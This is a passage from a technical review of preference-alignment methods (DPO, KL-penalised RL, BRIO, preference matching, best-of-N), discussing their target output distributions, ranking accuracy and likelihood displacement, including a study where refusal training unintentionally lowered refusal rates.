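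These results are compatible if training can build up a skill in steps. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares several attempts at the same problem, so if every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) samples heavily to find problems at the edge of the model's ability and adds a little guidance from a teacher on some of them. Some attempts then succeed, so ordinary reinforcement learning can work. The method improved pass@256 more consistently than reinforcement learning alone.

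A model's initial samples don't set a fixed limit on what training can achieve, but training still needs some successes to start from. It is less certain how far the findings extend to preference alignment, because no program can check whether an essay is moving or advice is tactful.

Developers can also get better candidates without training the model. *Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) does this for best-of-N. Its method finds high-reward examples related to the user's request, has the reference model rewrite them in the task's format and style, and places them in the prompt. It then draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward.

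Lei and colleagues report better results on mathematics and safety benchmarks for the same N, and equal results with a smaller N. Even a modest improvement in the samples can save a lot of computation. If the examples raised the chance of a good response from 1% to 10%, a 95% chance of finding at least one would take 29 samples instead of about 300. But the method needs a store of good examples from related tasks, so someone must already have found good answers to similar requests.

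## Which output distribution each method aims for

Two policies can rank the same answers identically and still give the wrong answer at very different rates. Every training method therefore aims for a particular output distribution, even when its description mentions only a ranking.

### Five ways to divide the probability

Maximum likelihood, the objective of supervised fine-tuning, makes recorded answers as probable as possible. If the data contain one answer per prompt, the ideal policy always gives that answer. BRIO, a summarisation method, keeps most of the probability on the recorded answer and spreads the rest over other responses according to their quality. Preference matching gives each response a probability equal to its chance of being people's first choice. DPO and other KL-penalised methods shift the reference distribution towards responses with higher rewards. Training on reward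 alone puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recorded answer (A) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Spread by quality | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| In proportion to choices | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.74 |
| Reference tilted by reward, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Best response only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

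The second row is only an example, because BRIO specifies the order of the probabilities but not their values. In the last row, A and B tie for best, so any split between them earns the same reward. Only the tilted target depends on the reference probabilities, which is why the vague answer C has the highest probability only under that target.

### BRIO and the single recorded answer

*BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presented an early argument against the one-answer target. A summariser that reached this target would give zero probability to every summary except the recorded one, so it could not tell good alternatives from bad ones, as a program searching for a summary must. The paper tested BART, a pre-trained model, on the best and worst of its own candidate summaries for each news article, as measured by word overlap with the recorded summary (ROUGE). BART gave the better candidate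 the higher probability only 54.8% of the time.

A common adjustment, label smoothing, moves a small share of the probability from the recorded token to all other tokens equally. BRIO also sets aside a share $\varepsilon$, but divides it among whole summaries in order of quality. If $S^*$ is the recorded summary and $M$ the quality measure, the target satisfies

$$p(S^*) = 1-\varepsilon, \qquad \sum_{S \neq S^*} p(S) = \varepsilon, \qquad p(S_i) > p(S_j) \;\text{ whenever }\; M(S_i) > M(S_j).$$

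To approach it, BRIO generates candidates, numbers them from best to worst, and adds a ranking loss to the usual fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \gamma \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big), \qquad f(S) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(S \mid x)}{|S|^{a}}.$$

The exponent $a$ adjusts for length, and the required lead grows with the difference in rank. The fine-tuning term is necessary because the ranking loss compares only complete summaries, so a model trained on that loss alone could no longer write summaries, though it could choose between them.

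On a large set of news articles, BRIO raised the ROUGE-1 score from BART's 44.3 to 47.8. BRIO's learned ranking of candidates also mattered during search. Widening the search from 4 candidates to 100 lowered BART's score to 42.8 but raised BRIO's to 48.2. The phrase "click here" appears in 331 of the 11,490 reference summaries. BART reproduced it in 96 of its own summaries and BRIO in none, probably because candidates with the phrase scored badly.

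BRIO still ended up far from its target. It ordered the best and worst candidates correctly 79.6% of the time, but across 16 of its own candidates, the average rank correlation between probability and quality was only 0.18, compared with 0.05 for BART. Quality was measured against a single reference summary. Training with a measure of similarity in meaning rather than word overlap gave nearly the same ROUGE gain, so BRIO did not simply learn to exploit ROUGE.

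### Probabilities that match people's choices

Suppose 51% of people prefer one response and 49% another. A policy that maximises reward will always give the first. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, propose that the policy should reproduce the split instead. They call a policy preference matching if

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}},$$

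which is the Plackett-Luce probability that $y$ would win if every possible response were on the list.

They then worked out which penalty leads to this policy. Let $R(\pi)$ be a bonus that depends on a response's probability, and maximise $\sum_i \pi_i \big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big)$ over probabilities that add up to 1. At the optimum, $r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i)$ has the same value for every response. A matching policy has $r_i = \log \pi_i$ plus a constant, so

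$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + \text{constant}.$$

The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating gives $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of $-\log \pi$ over the policy's responses is its entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Preference matching therefore maximises reward plus entropy, which is the same as the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives every possible text the same probability.

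No useful language model is like that reference, because nearly all possible texts are nonsense. A reward 20 points lower would make each nonsense text half a billion times less likely than a sensible one, but nonsense texts outnumber sensible ones by far more than that. Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with the entropy bonus, and its text became unreadable. The perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model chooses between at each step, was 2,344, compared with 7 after ordinary KL-penalised training.

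They solved this by applying the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model and keeping the usual KL penalty for the rest. They measured the match by comparing the policy's odds between two generated responses with the reward model's predicted preference. The divergence between the two fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B.

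This measure applies to exact texts, so it partly reflects length and wording. A policy could express two opinions in the right proportion and still score badly if one opinion took more words.

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) reaches the same target directly from comparisons, without a reward model. Its loss for a pair is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \log\left(1 + \left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right]^{\alpha}\right).$$

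At $\alpha = 1$, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy produces $y_w$, given that it produces one of the two responses. Training makes this probability match the share of people who prefer $y_w$. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data cover every pair, the loss has a single minimum, at probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. In the toy example, the policy would give D 12% of the time at $\alpha = 2$, 5% at $\alpha = 1$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.5$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, only the best responses remain. For ranked lists, the method uses the Plackett-Luce formula with $\pi_\theta^\alpha$ in place of $e^{r}$, and the minimum is the same.

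That result applies to the preference loss alone. The full method adds a KL penalty, measured on the policy's own samples, which pulls the target back towards the reference model. In tests with Llama 2 7B, the method won 61.6% of comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model, compared with 59.2% for DPO. On ranked lists of four children's stories, it won 68.5%, versus 67.0% for listwise DPO. These tests measured quality, not whether the policy's answers came out in the same proportions as people's preferences.

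Both methods also treat every wording as a separate option, which causes the many-wordings failure described earlier. In the toy example, the clear explanation gets 80% of the probability because it has two wordings, but it would get 67% with one.

### The reference distribution tilted by reward

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what KL-penalised training would produce if it worked perfectly. Dividing one optimal probability by another removes $Z(x)$ and leaves

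$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

For A and C in the toy example, the first term is −log 5 and the second is $1/\beta$. They cancel at the crossing point given earlier, where $\beta$ is about 0.62 and A, B and C each have a probability of 0.32.

At $\beta = 1$, C is the most probable single response, but A and B give the same clear explanation and have a combined probability of 0.47, against 0.43 for C. Sampling is therefore more likely to produce the clear explanation than the vague one, while always choosing the most probable response would produce the vague one every time.

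The formula also implies that when two responses have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their odds from the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another with the same reward, the optimal policy does too. When $\beta$ is small, even a slight difference in reward changes the odds enormously. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that with $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes a response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that the reference model gives equally often.

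*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the tilt as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior over responses and the reward as the evidence. In this interpretation, the reference model is part of the target distribution, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the evidence gets.

Some developers reverse the two distributions in the KL penalty, hoping to preserve variety. The usual penalty, called reverse KL in this context, averages over the policy's responses, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. Researchers often describe reverse KL as seeking one peak of a distribution and forward KL as covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition does not carry over, because changing the penalty also changes the target. With forward KL the optimal policy is

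$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the toy example at $\beta = 1$, this gives A and B 0.26 each, C 0.36 and D 0.13.

This target also concentrates on the best strategy as $\beta$ shrinks, though more slowly than the reverse-KL target. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the total probability of all other strategies is at most $\beta(1 - \nu)/\Delta$, where $\nu$ is the best strategy's probability under the reference model and $\Delta$ is its lead in reward. If the clear explanation counts as one strategy, the bound at $\beta = 0.1$ is 8% and the actual probability is 6%, compared with about 0.01% under reverse KL at the same $\beta$.

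### Probability mixes correctness with frequency

In the tilted target, C is more probable than A because the reference model generates it more often. Every language model favors some responses to some degree for reasons other than quality, so a response's raw probability is a poor measure of how good it is. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct names for the same event, but a model will usually generate the first. Differences in length make raw probability an even less reliable measure.

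In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to separate correctness from frequency. They compare two uses of the same model: as a generator, which answers a question, and as a validator, which gives the probability that a proposed answer is correct. Asked for an example of a noble gas, a generator will name helium far more often than oganesson, but a good validator should accept both.

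Their correction comes from an idealised agent that is unsure which answers are correct but never gives one it believes to be wrong. Let $p_V(y)$ be its confidence that $y$ is correct. The probability that it gives $y$ is

$$p_G(y) = p_V(y)\, a(y),$$

where $a(y)$ is its average chance of choosing $y$ when it believes $y$ to be correct. Now ask the agent for a wrong answer. It gives $y$ with probability

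$$p_{G'}(y) = \big(1 - p_V(y)\big)\, b(y),$$

where $b(y)$ is its average chance of choosing $y$ when it believes $y$ to be wrong. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

$$\log \frac{p_V(y)}{1 - p_V(y)} = \log p_G(y) - \log p_{G'}(y) + \log \frac{b(y)}{a(y)}.$$

Rodriguez and colleagues assume that the last term is close to zero, because a common word is common in right and wrong answers alike. The corrected score is then $\log p_G(y) - \log p_{G'}(y)$. Some invented figures show the effect:

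| Answer | Asked for a noble gas | Asked for a wrong answer | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 40% | 0.4% | 4.6 |
| Oganesson | 0.4% | 0.004% | 4.6 |
| Hydrogen | 1% | 30% | −3.4 |

Raw probability puts hydrogen, which is wrong, above oganesson. The corrected score puts both noble gases level and hydrogen far below.

The assumption looks doubtful for this question. There are only seven noble gases but countless wrong answers, so any one wrong answer competes with many more alternatives, and $b(y)$ should usually be smaller than $a(y)$. But a weaker assumption is enough for ranking. If $b(y)/a(y)$ is about the same for every answer to a question, it shifts all their scores equally and doesn't change their order.

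FLORA trains the model by applying the pairwise logistic loss to the corrected scores, and the validator determines which of two responses should score higher. Labelled examples add ordinary fine-tuning terms for both uses of the model. A version that takes less compute subtracts the log-probability of the text without any prompt. DPO's implicit reward makes a similar subtraction, but uses an earlier model's log-probability for the same prompt. Neither loss requires a rare correct answer to become as likely as a common one.

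Rodriguez and colleagues tested how often a correct response scored above an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. For Gemma 2 9B on prompts with detailed instructions, the raw log-probability scored the correct response higher 57.5% of the time. Subtracting the response's log-probability without a prompt raised this to 81.0% before any training. FLORA reached 85.1%, compared with 74.9% for the best earlier method of aligning generator and validator. On Python problems with Gemma 4 31B, FLORA scored 94.2% and that earlier method 86.9%, and FLORA's correlation between generator and validator was 27 points higher than the next best method's.

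Across six combinations of task and model, FLORA came first in four, tied in one, and lost the last to plain fine-tuning by five points. Using the request for a wrong answer as the correction, instead of the text alone, cut the 85.1% to 60.8%. The method also treats correctness as binary, and Rodriguez and colleagues don't show that it improves the answer a user would see under greedy decoding.

### Ranks as order statistics

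*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, from October 2026, derives a target from ranks alone. It assumes that the $K$ candidates are independent draws from one distribution and that no two are equally good. Let $u$ be the share of draws that a response beats. To finish in place $i$, it must lose to exactly $i-1$ of the other candidates and beat the rest, which happens with probability

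$$\binom{K-1}{i-1}(1-u)^{i-1}\,u^{K-i}.$$

When ranked against four other draws, a response that beats 90% of draws comes first 66% of the time, second 29% and third 5%. Statisticians call the item in a given place an order statistic. The distribution of the first-place order statistic is the distribution of the best-of-N winner.

The method combines these distributions into two mixtures, one weighted towards the top places and one towards the bottom. Let $R(y)$ be the ratio of a response's probability in the first mixture to its probability in the second. Training estimates how far apart the mixtures are, using one of a family of measures called f-divergences, and the optimal policy tilts the reference model by an increasing function of $R(y)$. With the reverse-KL version,

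$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, R(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

For two candidates, $R(y) = u/(1-u)$, where $u$ is the response's percentile written as a fraction. At $\beta = 1$, a median response keeps its original weight, a response at the 90th percentile has its weight multiplied by 9, and a response at the 99th percentile has its weight multiplied by 99.

When $\beta$ is 1 or less and the candidates come from the reference model, the weights climb so steeply near the top that they add up to infinity, and no policy can match the formula exactly. The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, so the theory does not determine which distribution training would reach.

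The version based on total variation, another f-divergence, has a different limitation because its ideal score depends only on whether $R(y)$ is above or below 1. The score separates good responses from bad ones but doesn't distinguish the best responses from other good ones.

The assumptions do not fit the experiment's data either. Each list had one response from each of five model setups of deliberately unequal ability. The weakest setup's response came last in 80% of lists, compared with the 20% expected if all five responses were independent draws from one distribution. The reward model gave exact ties in 11.5% of lists, partly because of rounding. The experiment excluded those lists and any in which two neighbouring scores were less than 0.5 apart, keeping 2,279 of 3,854. Training and testing therefore did not include near-ties, the difficult case for any ranking method.

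On these clean rankings, the total-variation version of the method beat the untrained Qwen2.5 1.5B in 81.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 mini, while the Mallows loss did so in 58.8% and listwise DPO in 56.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rates were 55.3%, 50.8% and 48.6%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the method reproduced the whole order best but picked the top response only 28.4% of the time, less often than listwise DPO (30.5%) or the untrained model (29.3%). A score that cannot distinguish the best response from good ones could cause this, though on the 1.5B model the method picked the top response more often than both listwise DPO and the untrained model.

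### The case for a spread target

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know how customers are split, such as 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, but a policy that always outputs the majority's choice doesn't show the proportions.

The tilted target can distort such a split badly. If the reference model gives one of two responses 99% of the time and 70% of people prefer the other, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ still gives the less preferred response about 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. Even a perfect reward model doesn't prevent collapse, because the bias comes from the reference model. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

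Variety also matters when several answers are equally good. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. In all but one run with the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it already favoured before training.

The training process must have caused part of this collapse. With equal rewards, the policy that is optimal under the objective keeps the reference model's odds between 1 and 2, so it should still give 2 sometimes. Any run that settled on 2 moved against those odds. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes a narrower claim than the title, limiting it to common settings such as a weak penalty or equal rewards.

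Their remedy changes the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold. It takes the good response $z$ that the reference model finds likeliest and sets the reward of every other good response to

$$r(x,z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The extra reward exactly cancels the reference model's bias, so all good responses become equally likely. If every correct answer in the toy example counts as good, A, B and C get 0.31 each and D gets 0.07 at $\beta = 1$. The choice of threshold matters a lot here because the vague answer is now as likely as a clear one. With this change, many runs on the number task gave 1 and 2 about equally often.

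*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing the resulting pressure. Its method divides each outcome's reward by its probability, which gives rare good outcomes a stronger push, and aims for probabilities proportional to reward. The toy answers would then have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, but if every score were 10 points higher, they would be 0.27, 0.27, 0.24 and 0.22. A Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero, so this target suits tasks with a meaningful reward scale better than it suits human preferences.

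*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives some probability to every response that the reference model could give, and describes this as preventing collapse. The proof does not contradict the points above, because that probability can be far too small to matter. At $\beta = 0.1$, the toy policy would give D about three times in a billion answers.

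### The case for a concentrated target

Preference matching would give the wrong answer D 5% of the time, because 5% of choices would go to it. But someone who asks why the sky is blue doesn't benefit from getting wrong answers in proportion to how often people choose them. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and want matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

Extra spread in the output distribution can hurt mathematical reasoning. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions of the KL penalty on Qwen3 1.7B and got better results with reverse KL. The paper attributes the difference to forward KL keeping the policy's entropy higher than was useful.

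A small model may also be unable to spread its probability widely without producing invalid outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded valid outputs in toy models that choose each token based only on the previous one. Reinforcement learning made nearly all outputs valid, but they became much less varied and the policy moved away from the intended distribution. Among models of this kind, the one that best covered the intended distribution, as measured by forward KL, produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. The conflict between validity and coverage should be milder for large language models, which are far more flexible.

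Even for matters of taste, the better target depends on how many responses the user sees. Suppose 70% of users want a short answer and 30% want a detailed one, and the policy has no information about which a given user prefers. A policy that always gives a short answer pleases 70% of users. A policy that matches the split, giving short answers 70% of the time and detailed ones 30% of the time, pleases a user with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. If each user sees two independent responses and needs to like only one, the matching policy succeeds 79% of the time, while the policy that always gives a short answer stays at 70%. Best-of-N also benefits from varied responses, because a judge can pick a detailed answer for a user who wants one only if the policy sometimes produces it.

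## What training does to the ranking and the probabilities

The targets described so far are what each method would produce if training worked perfectly. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) checked how close real models come by measuring their ranking accuracy on 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. They tested open models with up to about seven billion parameters, including several that developers had already trained on preferences.

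### Ranking accuracy before and after training

Two of the models, Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B, have public versions from before and after DPO. The table shows ranking accuracy for both versions, first by the total probability of each response and then by the average per token.

| Dataset | Zephyr, total | Zephyr, per token | Tülu 2, total | Tülu 2, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 46.2% → 46.5% | 49.5% → 50.9% | 46.7% → 46.1% | 51.8% → 51.4% |
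| Reddit answers | 23.5% → 23.4% | 43.9% → 42.5% | 23.4% → 23.4% | 44.4% → 45.3% |
| AlpacaFarm | 41.5% → 42.1% | 54.5% → 54.3% | 41.9% → 42.1% | 53.2% → 53.4% |
| Synthetic instructions | 78.9% → 79.6% | 94.3% → 95.1% | 77.8% → 77.7% | 94.3% → 94.4% |

DPO changed none of these figures by more than 1.4 points. Most accuracies based on total probability are below 50% because people tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower probabilities. Averaging per token removes much of this effect, but accuracy is still below 60% on every dataset except the synthetic one. That dataset is so easy that GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, scores 81.5% per token.

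The results are no better on UltraFeedback, the dataset both developers used for DPO, so a mismatch between the training data and the datasets in the table does not seem to explain the poor results there. Chen and colleagues counted how often a model ranked all four responses to a prompt in the right order. Ranking by per-token probability, Zephyr got the full order right for 2.7% of prompts before DPO and 3.5% after it, while a random order would be right 4.2% of the time.

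They also ran DPO themselves on the helpful dialogue data, three times on each of three models, and tracked the training pairs. In a run with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs when the validation loss reached its minimum. The loss fell mainly because the policy widened its margin on pairs it already ordered correctly.

Chen and colleagues calculated how accurately a policy would rank responses if it perfectly optimized the objective. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, such a policy multiplies the reference model's odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$ by $\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$. They applied this formula to AlpacaFarm, which has four votes on each pair, using values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. For Zephyr, the median ideal accuracy was 99% and the actual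 accuracy was 42% when responses were ranked by total probability. When they were ranked by probability per token, the figures were 98% and 54%.

The ideal figures are probably too high. The calculation treats a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, but four votes are too few to establish odds that high. At $\beta = 0.1$, those odds would let the ideal policy rank the better response first even if the reference model gave the worse one nearly $10^{30}$ times the probability. With a more cautious estimate of 5 to 1, that factor falls to about $10^7$. The lowest ideal accuracy for Zephyr, 90% by total probability, is also hard to reconcile with the formula. At $\beta = 10$, even a unanimous vote only doubles the reference model's odds in favour of the better response, so the ideal policy should rank most pairs as the reference model does, and the reference model ranks only 42% of pairs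 correctly.

### The margin needed to reverse an order

The stubbornness of the ranking follows from the DPO loss. Let $c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ be the rejected response's head start under the reference model, and let $m = \hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l)$ be the implicit reward margin. Writing out the implicit rewards gives

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \frac{m}{\beta} - c.$$

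The preferred response therefore becomes the more probable one only when $m > \beta c$, so the loss on the pair must fall below $\log(1 + e^{-\beta c})$. The table shows what this requires at $\beta = 0.1$. Head starts are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. The push is the factor $\sigma(-m)$ in the gradient, and it equals 0.5 at the start of training.

| Head start | Reference odds against the preferred response | Margin needed | Loss needed | Push left at that point |
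|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 nats (C against A) | 5 to 1 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 10 nats | 22,000 to 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 50 nats | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The clear answer A overtakes the vague answer C after the loss drops slightly from its starting value of 0.69. If C instead started 50 nats ahead, the loss would have to fall almost to zero before A overtook it, and the gradient would fade long before that. Gaps this large are ordinary. If a model gives each token a probability of about 0.6, a response 98 tokens longer than the other starts 50 nats behind.

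One pair in the dialogue data has a gap of 458 nats. A user says they will check a VPN provider's reviews on Trustpilot. The preferred response is a long paragraph about choosing a VPN, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." After training, the average loss on this pair was 3.05, well above the starting value, so training had on balance moved the policy in the wrong direction. Many readers would prefer the rejected response, though. Chen and colleagues note that in the pairs easiest to learn, the preferred response is usually clearly better.

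Even perfect training would leave some of these pairs in the wrong order. If 99% of people prefer one response, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is log 99, or about 4.6. At $\beta = 0.1$, reversing a 50-nat log-probability gap in the reference model takes a reward gap of more than 5.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss, makes the limit explicit. It trains the difference between the two log-ratios, $m/\beta$, towards a fixed target of $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a constant that the developer chooses. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5 nats. If the reference model favoured the rejected response by 50 nats, that response would still be 45 nats ahead when the loss reached zero.

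Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive the same margin condition but draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback have different objectives whenever the optimal policy gives a rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. But the derivation of DPO requires only that the reward differences are right. In the toy example at $\beta = 1$, the KL-penalised optimum gives C a higher probability than A, and the same policy minimises the DPO loss for Bradley-Terry preferences. They propose adding a constraint that favours policies in which the preferred response is more probable. This is better understood as a different target than as a repair to the derivation, although they report that it outperforms existing methods on standard benchmarks.

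### Whether raw probability is the right test

Chen and colleagues consider the order by probability more important in practice than the order by implicit reward, because users receive samples from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model. But they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality, and the VPN example suggests why. Suppose a policy gave a paragraph of advice 99% of the time and "You're welcome" 1% of the time. The advice could be worded in so many ways that any particular paragraph would be far less probable than "You're welcome". Ranking accuracy would count the pair as wrong, even though nearly every user would get the kind of response the annotator preferred.

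Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a test that matches the loss. Contextual preference accuracy is the share of judgements in which the policy has raised the preferred response's odds against the other one, compared with the reference model. Pairs whose odds haven't changed count as half. The training loss limits how far this accuracy can fall short of the best possible:

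$$\text{shortfall} \leq \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}},$$

where the excess is measured against the lowest loss that any predictor of preferences could reach. An excess of 0.005 guarantees a shortfall of at most 10 percentage points.

A policy may be unable to get the excess that low, however large the network, because DPO can represent only preferences that come from differences between scores. Suppose people prefer A to C, C to D, and A to D, each with probability 0.73. The order is consistent, but each preference implies a score difference of about 1. The first two together put A about 2 above D, while the third puts it only about 1 above. Wills and colleagues call the average squared size of such discrepancies triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

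Their measure can reach 100% while every listed response becomes less probable, so a high score doesn't show that the policy's answers have improved.

Neither kind of accuracy reliably tracks win rate. Chen and colleagues followed Pythia 2.8B through DPO training and had GPT-4 compare its responses with the reference model's on 500 training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model's parameters moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, although test loss was still improving. In a second experiment, they changed the weight of the reference model's log-ratio in the loss. The two measures moved together only when that weight was at least 1.25 times its usual value. Both experiments used one small model and one dataset, so the turning point may differ for other models.

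One policy can have a better DPO loss than another but a worse win rate, even with fresh samples and exact preference probabilities for every pair. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows this with an example in which the starting model gives three possible responses 10%, 50% and 40% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues cite the low ranking accuracies as a reason to treat alignment as a learning-to-rank task and train on whole lists of responses with a smoothed NDCG loss. *FocalPO* (2025) instead concentrates training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, because DPO puts the most weight on misordered pairs but rarely corrects their order.

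### How a preferred response loses probability

DPO can make a preferred response less likely even as it raises that response's probability relative to the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the training loss. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. The displacement is benign, in their terms, if those responses are about as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

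To rule out complicated causes, they trained the model in each run on a single prompt with one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Opposite or different answers that gained |
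|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |

In the last row, most of the displacement was benign because the probability moved to other spellings of "yes". The damage came from pairs of responses with similar meanings.

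The cause lies in how a language model turns its internal state into probabilities. The network summarises the text so far as a vector $h$, called a hidden embedding, and the last layer holds a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. The token's probability is proportional to $e^{W_z \cdot h}$. To raise $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Each token's log-probability then changes in proportion to

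$$W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}),$$

apart from a term that is the same for all tokens. When the two answers are similar, most of what they share cancels in the difference. What remains may have little to do with the preferred answer and may even point away from it.

A simplified version with two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis, shows how "Yes" can become the most likely answer. Let "Yes" be (1, 0), "No" (−1, 0) and "Never" (−1.5, 1). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (0.5, −1), which leads towards agreement because "Never" is the stronger denial. Each step of $h$ in this direction raises the exponent for "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers those for "No" and "Never" by 0.5 and 1.75. If the three answers start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, four steps take "Yes" to 0.87 and "No" to 0.13. The odds of "No" against "Never" rise by a factor of 148, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the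 loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. In a real network, the token vectors also change during training, which can strengthen or weaken the effect.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that predicts displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred and rejected responses. Then

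$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained separately on five subsets of 512 pairs. In every model they tested, training on subsets with higher scores lowered the preferred responses' probability more, while training on those with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

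### Safety training that reduced refusals

The same effect appeared in a more realistic test, in which Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and when both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. On the training requests, DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. The drops on new requests were similar.

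For more than 70% of requests, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", some of the probability moved to the opposite answer, compliance. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered refusal rates, and so did training only on pairs of compliant responses. The second result shows that probability leaving compliant responses can go to other compliant responses instead of refusals.

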